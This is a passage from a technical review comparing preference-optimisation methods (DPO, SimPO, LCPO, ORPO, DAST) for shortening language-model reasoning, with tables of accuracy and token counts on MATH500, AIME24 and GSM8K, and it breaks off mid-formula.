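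These pairs shortened the model's responses and mostly preserved accuracy on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy fell on AIME24, on the hardest level of MATH500 and on the harder coding problems. Griggs and colleagues attribute the fall to underthinking, which means stopping too early or abandoning a line of reasoning too soon. Here, the model gave a final answer without checking it enough.

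To correct this, they added 1,000 pairs that favour a longer response. The rejected response is the shortest wrong one, and the chosen response is the shortest correct one that exceeds it in length. For example, if the model's correct responses to a question have 900 and 3,000 tokens and its shortest wrong response has 600, the original rule favours the 900-token response over the 3,000-token one, and the additional rule favours it over the 600-token one. Together, the rules discourage both the overlong response and the short wrong one. The additional rule applies only to questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, so it encourages longer reasoning on harder questions. The new mixture restored accuracy on the hardest mathematics benchmarks.

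Training on mathematics alone shortened responses to coding problems by more than 25%, which suggests that the model had learned to be brief in general. It kept its accuracy on easy coding problems but lost some on medium and hard ones. The researchers then added 500 pairs from coding problems, again with the shortest correct response as chosen and the longest correct response as rejected. Accuracy recovered and responses became shorter still. Since these pairs also favoured brevity, the recovery can't have come from rewarding longer reasoning. The model may have needed examples of what it could leave out of a coding solution without making it wrong.

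Griggs and colleagues also trimmed the chosen mathematics responses, keeping the first correct solution and one additional solution. The Tencent version continues to the second *correct* solution, so it keeps more text when incorrect solutions come between the two correct ones. In the Berkeley tests, keeping just one additional solution gave shorter responses than the Tencent version and maintained accuracy. The researchers didn't trim the coding responses, which almost never contained more than one complete program.

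They trained the model with SimPO, using $\beta = 2.0$ and a target margin of $\gamma = 0.3$. With these settings, the chosen response's typical token needs to be only about 16% more probable than the rejected one's, compared with 65% in the earlier example. The results were sensitive to the settings, and the researchers tried only a limited range. Supervised fine-tuning on the shortest responses again had little effect, cutting length by less than 5%.

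The final model used 37% fewer tokens on AIME24 and 57% fewer on the hardest coding problems. The research team, NovaSky, reports that it matched the starting model's accuracy across their benchmarks and that it was trained on 10,000 pairs. The whole process cost about $275 in rented computing time: about $190 for generating the responses, $25 for trimming them and $60 for the SimPO training. Anyone repeating the recipe would therefore save the most by sampling fewer responses.

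### Rules that compare correct with incorrect responses

*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) mixes length with correctness more than Kimi Team does. Its "min length" rule pairs the shortest correct response, as the preferred one, with the longest incorrect response. Its "max length" rule pairs the longest correct response, again preferred, with the shortest incorrect one. Neither rule pairs two correct responses, so if a model trained this way became both shorter and more accurate, we could not tell from the pairs alone how much of the gain came from the difference in length and how much from the difference in correctness.

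The following table applies the rules to one invented problem, for which the model has given three correct responses, of 900, 1,200 and 3,000 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 600 and 2,000 tokens. Trimming would come after the rules are applied.

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* | 900, correct | 3,000, correct |
| Kimi Team | 900, correct | 2,000, wrong; 3,000, correct |
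| Griggs and colleagues, main pairs | 900, correct | 3,000, correct |
| Griggs and colleagues, added pairs | 900, correct | 600, wrong |
| *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, min length | 900, correct | 2,000, wrong |
| *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, max length | 3,000, correct | 600, wrong |

Hong and colleagues would leave this problem out, because they train only on problems that the model always solves. They report that training with a loss they designed cut the average length by more than half while maintaining performance. Other researchers pair responses by length alone, without an answer key.

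Developers can also select responses by content. The knowledge-grounding paper lists the pieces of knowledge relevant to a question and measures how many of them a response uses, a score called knowledge recall. In one example, two responses reached the correct answer, one using three of eight pieces and the other seven. (The printed recall for the second is 75%, which would be six of eight.) Preferring correct responses with low recall favours concise reasoning without a token count. Recall may also be a better guide to redundancy than length, since a response can be long because the problem requires many steps. However, someone first has to identify the relevant knowledge for every question, which isn't necessary for counting tokens.

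### When the longer response is the better one

The same kind of pair can lengthen reasoning if a developer reverses the labels. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025) trained models with DPO, using long chains of thought as chosen responses and short ones as rejected responses. In models that had already learned long reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, this raised accuracy on mathematics by 8.6% and response length by 25.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses, solved 19 more of the 500 problems in MATH500, improving from 87.4% to 91.2%.

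This gain is larger than any accuracy difference in the Tencent group's comparison on the same test set. The extra length may not have caused it, because long and short chains of thought can also differ in quality. Still, the result suggests that a developer should check whether a model's later rounds are redundant before training it to drop them. QwQ-32B-Preview usually had the correct answer by the end of its first round, but a smaller or less thoroughly trained model may not.

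## Which shortens reasoning better, DPO or SimPO?

The two most direct comparisons give opposite results. In the Tencent group's test on QwQ-32B-Preview, SimPO shortened solutions to MATH500 problems by 22.3% and DPO by 19.9%. Hong and colleagues tested a smaller model on the same problems and found that DPO shortened solutions by 33% and SimPO by only 11%. However, they ran SimPO at a tenth of DPO's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. This may explain much of the gap.

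### Two experiments with opposite results

In the Tencent experiment, SimPO's responses were on average 58 tokens shorter than DPO's. If the difference between the two models' lengths on the same problem had a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, the average over 500 problems would have a standard error of about 45 tokens, so a gap of 58 could easily be chance. DPO solved only eight more problems than SimPO, which could also be chance. The preprint of *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* gives no learning rate, $\beta$ or $\gamma$, so readers cannot check whether both losses had suitable settings.

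Hong and colleagues tested which loss learns a length preference fastest from little data. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempt 1,389 mathematics problems 16 times each, and it solved 988 of them every time. For each of these 988 problems, they paired the shortest response with the longest. They compared the methods after 50 training steps of eight pairs each, or 400 pairs in total. The table adds the learning rates from their list of settings. It includes ORPO, SimPER and the researchers' own LCPO, all described below.

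| Method | Learning rate | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.2 | 4,223 | 91.8 | 1,677 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 91.0 | 3,844 (−9%) | 89.4 | 805 (−52%) |
| DPO | 0.000005 | 92.0 | 2,823 (−33%) | 92.8 | 1,059 (−37%) |
| ORPO | 0.000005 | 91.2 | 3,137 (−26%) | 91.4 | 988 (−41%) |
| LCPO | 0.000005 | 91.4 | 2,033 (−52%) | 93.0 | 796 (−53%) |
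| SimPO | 0.0000005 | 91.8 | 3,750 (−11%) | 92.9 | 1,687 (+1%) |
| SimPER | 0.0000005 | 91.8 | 3,832 (−9%) | 92.2 | 1,629 (−3%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the token counts. The paper reports a 5.96% increase for SimPO on GSM8K, but a rise from 1,677 to 1,687 tokens is only 0.6%. On MATH500, DPO's responses were 927 tokens shorter than SimPO's, a difference far too large to be explained by which problems happened to be chosen. The number of MATH500 problems answered correctly varied by only six across the table.

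### When each loss is satisfied

Hong and colleagues look for an explanation in the losses. They write each one, where possible, as $-\log\sigma(R)$ and treat training as converged once $\sigma(R)$ is above 0.99, which they take to mean that $R$ exceeds a value $m$ of about 5. Let $D_\theta$ be the chosen response's total log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and $D_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. DPO reaches that point when

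$$D_\theta\;>\;D_{\text{ref}}+\frac{m}{\beta}$$

and SimPO, in the notation used earlier, when

$$a_w-a_l\;>\;\frac{\gamma+m}{\beta}$$

DPO's condition starts from the reference model's gap between the two responses, which differs from pair to pair. SimPO uses the constant $\gamma/\beta$ instead, so one value has to suit every pair. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that pairs with much text in common need a smaller $\gamma$, because the shared tokens require little separation. A model's solutions to the same problem often share much of their working, so a small $\gamma$ is probably right for shortening. Griggs and colleagues used 0.3, and Hong and colleagues used 0.5.

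The conditions are easier to compare as a change per token. This example assumes two responses of 2,250 tokens each that start with equal log-probabilities. The change is spread evenly across their tokens, raising each token's log-probability in the chosen response and lowering it in the rejected one.

| Loss | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Change in log-probability needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, as tested | 0.1 | | 0.011 |
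| DPO, lower $\beta$ | 0.01 | | 0.11 |
| SimPO, as tested | 2 | 0.5 | 1.38 |
| SimPO, smaller $\gamma$ | 2 | 0.3 | 1.33 |
| SimPO, higher $\beta$ | 10 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

With these settings, DPO's updates almost stop once each token's probability has changed by about 1%. SimPO's updates don't reach that point until each token's probability has changed by a factor of about four, up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. No token's probability can exceed 1, so most of that change would have to come from the rejected response, and in practice SimPO would keep changing the model long after DPO had almost stopped. Both losses depend strongly on $\beta$, while a modest change in $\gamma$ makes little difference to the point at which SimPO's updates almost stop.

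The convergence conditions don't predict that DPO will shorten responses more. They describe when a loss stops changing the model, and a loss that is harder to satisfy should, if anything, shorten responses more over a long training run. Hong and colleagues suggest that SimPO's averaging may converge better on long texts, which is the opposite of what one would expect from their table. They also warn that both losses depend heavily on their settings and can be unstable with little training data, which fits the results better than the convergence conditions do.

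### Learning rate and training length

The five preference methods fall into two groups by learning rate. On MATH500, the three methods with the higher rate cut length by 26% to 52%, and the two with the lower rate cut it by 9% to 11%. The groups are even further apart on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues noticed that the results cluster, but they tried to explain this by the form of the loss functions.

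They used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Step size therefore depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the scale of the loss. In 50 steps, the lower rate can move a parameter by roughly 0.000025 and the higher rate by ten times as much. The actual movement was smaller because the rate climbed from near zero during a warm-up lasting a tenth of the planned run. If the plan was three passes through all 988 problems, or about 370 steps, the warm-up lasted for about 37 of the 50 steps.

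Meng and colleagues recommend a low learning rate for SimPO, which is a sensible precaution because SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves. But LCPO has no reference model either, and at the higher rate it lost only four problems on MATH500. Hong and colleagues credit DPO's result to "proper tuning on hyperparameters", and SimPO may have needed similar tuning. With more training, SimPO can shorten reasoning, as it did for Griggs and colleagues with 10,000 pairs.

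The length limit on training texts also complicates the comparison. Hong and colleagues allowed 2,300 tokens per text, including the problem, but their chosen responses averaged 2,232 tokens and the rejected ones were much longer. If the software cut texts at the limit, most rejected responses ended mid-reasoning and many chosen responses lost their end marker. The limit also removed most of the difference in length within each pair, so DPO's tendency to give long responses more weight can't account for much of its lead.

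The two experiments may therefore be compatible. The method with the larger steps shortens reasoning more in a short run, but DPO nearly stops once its condition is met, so SimPO may catch up in a long one. The Tencent group drew its pairs from about 12,000 problems, so its run was probably the longer one, but this is a guess without the number of steps.

### LCPO

From their analysis, Hong and colleagues conclude that a loss for controlling length should have a margin that is easy to meet and should not reward imitation of the chosen response without a counterweight. Their proposal is length controlled preference optimisation (LCPO). (The same abbreviation also stands for an unrelated method, mentioned in *ORION* (2025), that holds reasoning to a token budget.)

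LCPO starts from the probability of a response's typical token, $p=\exp(a)$, where $a$ is the average log-probability that SimPO uses. Supervised fine-tuning, averaged over tokens, minimises $-\log p_w$, which is the same as

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}\Big)$$

The fraction is the odds of the typical token. Written this way, supervised fine-tuning compares the chosen response with an imaginary opponent whose odds are always 1. To converge, it would need a typical token probability above 99.3%. (The derivation then applies this figure to the product of 1,000 token probabilities, which is a slip, since $p$ is already an average. The true requirement is far weaker, though still hard to meet.) LCPO replaces the imaginary opponent with the rejected response:

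$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)\Big]$$

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but minimising that version would train the model to prefer the long response.

For example, if the typical token has a probability of 0.80 in the chosen response and 0.75 in the rejected one, their odds are 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, and the loss gives the chosen response a 4/(4+3), or 57%, chance of being preferred. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.85 and 0.70, the chance rises to 71%. With SimPO at $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the same change raises the chance only from 41% to 47%.

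Like SimPO, LCPO averages log-probability over tokens and uses no reference model. A small change in this average changes the log-odds by $1/(1-p)$ times as much, which is five times at an average token probability of $p=0.8$, so LCPO behaves much like SimPO with $\beta=5$ and no margin there. Yet LCPO cut the length of MATH500 responses by 51.86%, compared with 11.20% for SimPO. Length normalisation and the missing reference model cannot explain SimPO's weak result, because LCPO shares both. The remaining differences are the learning rate, the margin and how strongly the loss pushes the model.

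LCPO also cut tokens on other mathematics problems, by 46% to 65% across six test sets and two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues say that it needs no tuning, and support this by showing that varying its weight from 0.1 to 100 made little difference. Their settings do list a weight of 0.3, but with a note that it is not required.

But AdamW would make almost any single-term loss insensitive to a constant weight, because multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies both the gradient and the running estimate that divides it, so the constant cancels. DPO and SimPO should be just as insensitive. LCPO still needs a learning rate and a stopping point, and the test varied neither. The researchers also make only a modest direct claim against SimPO, that LCPO does better "at the early training stage".

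### SimPER, ORPO and the likelihood term

SimPER's loss is $p_l-p_w$. It keeps SimPO's length normalisation but drops the settings $\beta$ and $\gamma$, as well as the sigmoid. Hong and colleagues attribute SimPER's small effect to the missing sigmoid, which leaves it without a clear point of convergence. SimPER also had the lower learning rate, so its 9% cut is weak evidence about the loss itself.

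ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning:

$$-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)$$

The second term is LCPO's loss multiplied by $\lambda$, so comparing ORPO with LCPO shows the effect of the first, a likelihood term that rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. When Hong and colleagues compared them with $\lambda$ at 0.2, ORPO shortened MATH500 responses half as much as LCPO did. ORPO improved as they raised $\lambda$, and came close to LCPO at values above about 10, so the likelihood term held back shortening in this set-up. The Tencent group's results are weak evidence of the same effect, since RPO, which is DPO with a likelihood term, shortened responses slightly less than DPO alone. *D-COT* (2026) also uses ORPO, with 5,181 pairs, to make small models reason more efficiently.

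Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, found the opposite with the same 7-billion-parameter model that Hong and colleagues used. They built pairs with two existing methods, Kimi Team's rule and DAST, which adjusts a token budget to the difficulty of the problem. They trained on each set of pairs twice, once with the method's original loss and once with DPO plus a likelihood term. The token counts cover only correct answers.

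| Pairs | Loss | AIME24 accuracy (%) | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.8 | 7,346 | 92.4 | 3,709 |
| Kimi Team's rule | DPO | 51.3 | 6,144 | 90.4 | 2,777 |
| Kimi Team's rule | DPO with likelihood term | 55.8 | 6,077 | 92.8 | 2,373 |
| DAST | SimPO | 53.8 | 6,909 | 91.8 | 3,264 |
| DAST | DPO with likelihood term | 58.3 | 6,188 | 92.8 | 2,572 |

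On both sets of pairs, the version with the likelihood term produced shorter and more accurate reasoning. Only the Kimi Team rows isolate the effect of the term, because the DAST rows also differ in the rest of the loss.

Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to likelihood displacement. They followed 1,000 pairs of responses during training and found that DPO lowered the probability of both responses in 75.4% of pairs and raised both in 21.2%. It raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended, in only 3.4% of pairs, compared with about 14% for SimPO.

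Their explanation uses the gradients of the two log-probabilities, $g_w$ and $g_l$, which point in similar directions when the responses have much in common. A small DPO step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$. A long rejected response tends to have a large gradient, so the second term can outweigh the first and pull the chosen response down. SimPO divides each gradient by the response's length, and the chosen response then rises as long as

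$$g_w\cdot g_l\;<\;\frac{|y_l|}{|y_w|}\,\|g_w\|^2$$

If the rejected response is three times as long as the chosen one, SimPO's condition for the chosen response's probability to rise is three times as easy to meet. The condition for the rejected response's probability to fall is three times as strict, although Pan and colleagues call SimPO's requirements more lenient in general. SimPO therefore protects short chosen responses but pushes less strongly against long rejected ones.

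A likelihood term should help most when the chosen responses are far shorter than the model's usual output, which may explain why studies disagree about its effect. When Pan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on Kimi Team's chosen responses, the average length of all MATH500 responses fell by 41%, while DPO with Kimi Team's pairs cut it by only 12%. The Tencent group's chosen responses were only 27% shorter than the model's greedy responses, and imitating them cut length by 2%. Hong and colleagues' MATH500 results do not fit this explanation well, because their chosen responses were also very short, but they trained on only 400 pairs.

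### Other comparisons

Pan and colleagues' table doesn't show whether DPO or SimPO shortens reasoning better, because the two models were trained on different preference pairs. The ranking also depends on whether wrong answers are counted. Among correct answers on MATH500, DPO with Kimi Team's pairs cut tokens by 25% and SimPO with the DAST pairs cut them by 12%. Across all answers, DPO cut tokens by 12% and SimPO by 17%. The published averages imply that wrong answers averaged about 16,000 tokens for the DPO model and about 10,000 for the SimPO model.

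*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compared many losses on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, using the same two starting models. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's for both models, at 796 tokens against 921 and 505 against 533. On the same benchmark, Meng and colleagues mostly found SimPO's answers to be longer, so neither method consistently gives shorter answers even in chat. These results have little bearing on reasoning, because neither study chose its preference pairs for brevity.

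Some researchers prefer SimPO for theoretical reasons. *SteadyThought* (2026), for instance, builds on it because averaging makes the loss less sensitive to length differences within a pair. This is reasonable when those differences are a nuisance, but when the aim is to teach brevity, they are part of what the model should learn.

### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test of DPO and SimPO would use the same starting model and preference pairs for both, with a token limit high enough to fit nearly every response in full. The optimiser, batch size, number of training steps, test problems and sampling temperature should also match. Token counts should include wrong answers as well as right ones.

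Researchers should tune $\beta$ separately for DPO and SimPO, because its scale differs between the two losses. Each loss should get the same number of trials to find good values, including $\gamma$ for SimPO, and the same range of learning rates. Researchers should choose these settings on problems kept out of the final evaluation and repeat the final runs with different random seeds. Almost any loss will cut more tokens if the model is trained more aggressively, so they should compare token counts at equal accuracy, at several points in training.

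Training SimPO again on the same pairs at DPO's learning rate could settle much of the disagreement. This would take only a fraction of the roughly 10 GPU-hours that Hong and colleagues report for their whole LCPO pipeline with the 7-billion-parameter model, because most of that time goes to sampling responses that other runs can reuse. If SimPO then cut MATH500 responses by about a third, the learning rate would explain the gap. If the cut stayed near 11%, the cause would more likely be the loss or its values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

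## Must the preferred short answer be correct?

The preferred short answer does not always have to be correct, at least on mathematics problems that the model can mostly solve. Most of the methods described so far require the preferred response to be correct, which takes an answer key and many samples per problem. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, trained two small models to prefer the shorter of two responses without checking whether either was correct. Average length fell by about 30% to 60%, with modest changes in accuracy. Hong and colleagues also trained a model on pairs in which both responses were wrong, and its accuracy barely changed. Neither group tested these models on problems harder than those in MATH.

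### Length and accuracy across ten samples

Su and colleagues studied two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR and DeepSeek's R1-Distill. Each model wrote ten responses to each of about 7,500 questions from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH, the larger collection that MATH500 comes from. The researchers sorted the ten responses to each question by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank.

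| Model | Questions | Most accurate rank | Average tokens, right answers | Average tokens, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | fourth shortest | 667 | 842 |
| R1-Distill | MATH | second shortest | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| DeepScaleR | GSM8K | second shortest | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR | MATH | shortest | 2,460 | 6,106 |

In three of the four cases, accuracy rose with length at first and then fell. In the fourth, DeepScaleR on MATH, the shortest responses were the most accurate. In all four cases, the shortest of the ten responses was correct for over 60% of questions.

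Hard questions alone could produce the gap in length between right and wrong answers on MATH, so the gap isn't strong evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes. A model might always use 1,000 tokens on an easy question and get it right nine times in ten, and always use 7,000 on a hard one and get it right once in ten. Over equal numbers of attempts at each, its right answers would average 1,600 tokens and its wrong ones 6,400, even though length had no effect on its accuracy on either question.

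Harder questions lead to longer responses even when the model makes no mistakes. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both it and R1-Distill solved in all ten attempts, and 2,833 on those that only DeepScaleR solved in all ten.

Sorting by rank avoids this problem because it compares responses to the same question. It still doesn't show that length causes error, since a model that makes a mistake may then write more as it tries to recover. The researchers also stopped every response at about 8,000 tokens, and any response cut off before it gave an answer would probably count as wrong. If R1-Distill's completed wrong answers to MATH questions averaged 3,000 tokens, for example, about 70% of its wrong answers must have hit the limit to bring the average to 6,500.

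In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) examined ten reasoning models, most of them much larger, using 16 responses to each question. After subtracting each question's average length and accuracy, they found that shorter responses were still more accurate for most models, especially on harder mathematics. The share of reasoning steps in branches that the model later abandoned predicted accuracy better than length did. Removing these branches from incorrect chains of thought raised accuracy substantially. Long responses may therefore go wrong because failed attempts mislead the later steps, and training that only makes a model stop sooner would not remove those attempts.

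### Choosing the shorter of two unchecked responses

Generating more than eight responses per problem often takes more compute than the training itself, and developers then discard many of them. To reduce this compute, Su and colleagues sampled only two responses to each GSM8K or MATH question and always marked the shorter one as chosen. They trained with SimPO and tested the models on separate questions from the same two datasets, with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

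Su and colleagues plot accuracy over training and describe it as fluctuating without significant degradation. In the comparison between DPO and SimPO, their length result supports the suspicion that SimPO mainly needed more training, although the models differ in size. They used the same low learning rate and the same $\beta$ as Hong and colleagues, whose SimPO run shortened MATH500 responses by only 11%. But Hong and colleagues stopped after 50 steps of eight pairs, while one pass through 7,500 pairs at that batch size takes about 940 steps.

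Most of the reduction in length came from wrong answers. Right answers became only 10% to 25% shorter. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right in 2,500 tokens each and 20% wrong in 10,000 tokens each, for an average of 4,000. If right answers shrink by a fifth and wrong ones by half, the average falls by 35% to 2,600, and wrong answers account for 71% of the cut. A developer pays less for failed attempts, but users who only care about correct answers see a much smaller improvement than the overall figure.

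The pattern is clearer on GSM8K than on MATH, where right and wrong answers shrank at similar rates. If right and wrong answers each shrank by at most 25%, the overall average length could fall by 30% only if the model also gave fewer wrong answers. The published ranges may simply come from different points in training.

Nobody checked whether the chosen responses were correct, but many must have been. In the ten-sample test, DeepScaleR solved 71% of the MATH questions every time and failed 10% every time. For R1-Distill, the figures were 47% and 12%. On the questions a model solved only some of the time, the shorter response was more likely to be correct. The experiment shows that a minority of wrong chosen responses does little harm on these problems, but it is much weaker evidence about training mainly on wrong ones.

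### Training on problems the model never solved

Hong and colleagues came closer to testing that. They divided their training problems by how often the 7-billion-parameter model had solved them in 16 attempts, and trained a separate model on each group with their own loss, LCPO. For problems the model sometimes solved, they paired the shortest correct response with the longest wrong one. For problems it never solved, they paired the shortest response with the longest, so every chosen response was wrong.

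| Training problems | Number | Average chosen response (tokens) | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 92.2 | 4,223 | 91.8 | 1,677 |
| Always solved | 988 | 2,232 | 91.4 | 2,033 (−52%) | 93.0 | 796 (−53%) |
| Sometimes solved | 330 | 3,637 | 91.8 | 2,468 (−42%) | 92.7 | 1,068 (−36%) |
| Never solved | 52 | 3,681 | 92.0 | 3,130 (−26%) | 92.5 | 1,364 (−19%) |
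| All groups | | 3,270 | 91.8 | 2,954 (−30%) | 92.3 | 1,180 (−30%) |

The model trained only on wrong answers solved one fewer MATH500 problem and nine more GSM8K questions than it did before that training. Hong and colleagues conclude that models trained with their loss learn the length preference and that wrong labels do little harm.

The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only 52 problems. Hong and colleagues planned three passes through the data and used the model saved after 50 steps. At eight pairs per step, though, three passes through 52 pairs take about 20 steps, so either this model trained for fewer steps than the others or it saw each pair about eight times. The limit of 2,300 tokens per training text is also a bigger problem here, because the chosen responses averaged 3,681 tokens. If the software cut them off, many pairs consisted of two unfinished responses of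 equal length, which could teach the model how shorter responses tend to begin but not where to stop.

The researchers attribute the smaller cuts to the longer chosen responses in the harder groups. But the chosen responses for sometimes-solved and never-solved problems had almost the same average length, while the cuts were 42% and 26%, respectively. The number of pairs or the wrong answers could explain this difference. Training on 52 randomly selected problems from the always-solved group would help to separate these two explanations.

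### Why a wrong answer can still teach brevity

A preference loss responds to the difference between two responses. For each pair, DPO moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$$

where each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction that makes that response more probable. If two wrong solutions open with the same 300 tokens, including the same false step, those tokens contribute equally to both terms and cancel. Mistakes that appear in only one response do not cancel, but they vary from problem to problem. The difference in length points the same way in every pair, so over hundreds of pairs it should have more influence.

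In SimPO, length normalisation makes the cancellation incomplete. If the chosen response has 1,000 tokens and the rejected one has 3,000, their shared opening is pushed up three times as strongly as it is pushed down. SimPO would therefore make a shared mistake somewhat more probable, and LCPO would too, for the same reason. Both experiments above used one of these two losses, so DPO might tolerate wrong answers better.

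*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) tested whether a model learns from the content of the responses in a preference pair or from the difference between them. Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered the average to 1.1.

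In both cases, training on the pairs moved the model toward the chosen response and then past it. A model trained to prefer short responses could likewise end up writing responses shorter than the chosen ones. Checking the chosen responses for correctness ensures that they contain enough reasoning to reach the answer, but it does not prevent the model from becoming even briefer.

A model can also learn more than style from wrong answers. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on pairs of wrong answers in which the chosen one was less wrong. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. After training, up to 7% of answers became correct. The researchers also tested whether length could predict which answer was less wrong. Picking the longer one agreed with their measure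 of error 47% to 49% of the time, which is about chance. On tasks like these, preferring the shorter of two wrong answers would teach the model almost nothing about correctness. The answers had at most 1,024 tokens, so the same may not hold for long chains of thought.

### Where unchecked answers should cause trouble

Longer training is one risk. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning with a reward that penalised length in both right and wrong responses. The 4-billion-parameter model's responses at first became shorter without losing accuracy, but later grew again, mainly because wrong responses became longer. The researchers suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a valid solution, so it produced incoherent text. The same decline need not occur in Su and colleagues' method, which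 used a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new responses as the model changes. However, Geng and colleagues prove, for a much simpler classifier, that learning from two weak teachers works within a limited span of training, before the student starts to copy the teachers' errors.

*To Think or Not to Think* also suggests which test questions would reveal harm. On questions that the untrained models solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest for responses near the average length of a correct one, and was lower for shorter or longer ones. Length made little difference on easier questions, or on those the models almost never solved. A test on which the starting model scores 92% contains few questions in the 25% to 75% range, so the stable MATH500 results are weak evidence of safety.

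Some evidence also counts against this concern. When He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the length penalty, its accuracy improved on many questions it had previously solved only some of the time. Part of the improvement may be regression to the mean. A question can be placed in a low-accuracy group because of a few unlucky attempts, and its score would then tend to rise on a second test regardless of the training.

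Preferring shorter answers without checking them should do the most damage on tasks where a short answer is usually a guess. Problems like that seem rare in the mathematics data. Hong and colleagues dropped a problem the model sometimes solved if every wrong response was shorter than every correct one. Their published counts imply that this removed 19 of 349 problems, about 5%. On those problems, a rule that prefers the shorter of two responses would choose the wrong one whenever the other was correct. If most problems in a task were like this, the rule would train the model to guess.

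The risk is also greater for a model with no spare reasoning to cut. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning run on Llama 3.2 1B, which initially wrote only 78 tokens per GSM8K question. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, responses averaged 29 tokens and accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the smaller token penalty outweighed the reward lost to wrong answers. This run used an answer key, so checking correctness does not prevent a loss of accuracy if training favors brevity too strongly.

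A more cautious approach is to shorten reasoning only on problems the model has already mastered. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that this works significantly better than penalising length on every problem, and recommends stopping early. The approach requires some measure of correctness, but not necessarily an answer key. *PaceReasoner* (Jia, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model's short answers for agreeing with its own long ones. Across three models and four benchmarks, the short answers used fewer than 25 reasoning tokens and were on average 7.4 to 13.5 percentage points more accurate than those from the baseline methods.

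Su and colleagues' recipe could use this idea with almost no extra work by keeping a pair only if both responses reach the same answer. If the model solves a question half the time, and two wrong responses agree half the time, both responses would be right in 25% of pairs and both would give the same wrong answer in 12.5%. Two thirds of the pairs kept would therefore have a correct chosen response. The filter would still let through any mistake that the model makes consistently.

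## Can a model learn to think long only when the question is hard?

A model can learn this to some extent. Preference training can make it shorten its answers to easy questions more than those to hard ones. Two methods, DAST and Ada-R1, aim for this with different kinds of preference pairs. There is much weaker evidence that the longer reasoning on hard questions produces more correct answers. Researchers have tested both methods mainly on mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

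### Uniform shortening on hard problems

A rule that always prefers the shortest correct response ignores difficulty, so the model may also drop reasoning it needs. Pan and colleagues describe a decline in reasoning performance when either DPO or SimPO is used with such pairs. In a severe case from *DAST*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used SimPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to prefer the shortest correct response to each question over the longest. Its MATH500 responses shrank by 72.0% on the easiest of five difficulty levels and by 72.5% on the hardest. On AIME24, the model solved 11 of the 30 problems, down from 22, and its average response fell from 10,955 tokens to 2,580.

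The Tencent group's similar recipe did QwQ-32B-Preview little measurable harm on AIME24, but it also shortened responses there much less.

### How DAST builds its pairs

DAST stands for difficulty-adaptive slow thinking. Shen and colleagues, who work at the telecoms company China Unicom, estimate a question's difficulty from how often the model solves it. They sampled 20 responses to each question in the MATH training set, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, and gave each question a token budget:

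$$L_{\text{budget}}=p\,\bar L+(1-p)\,L_{\max}$$

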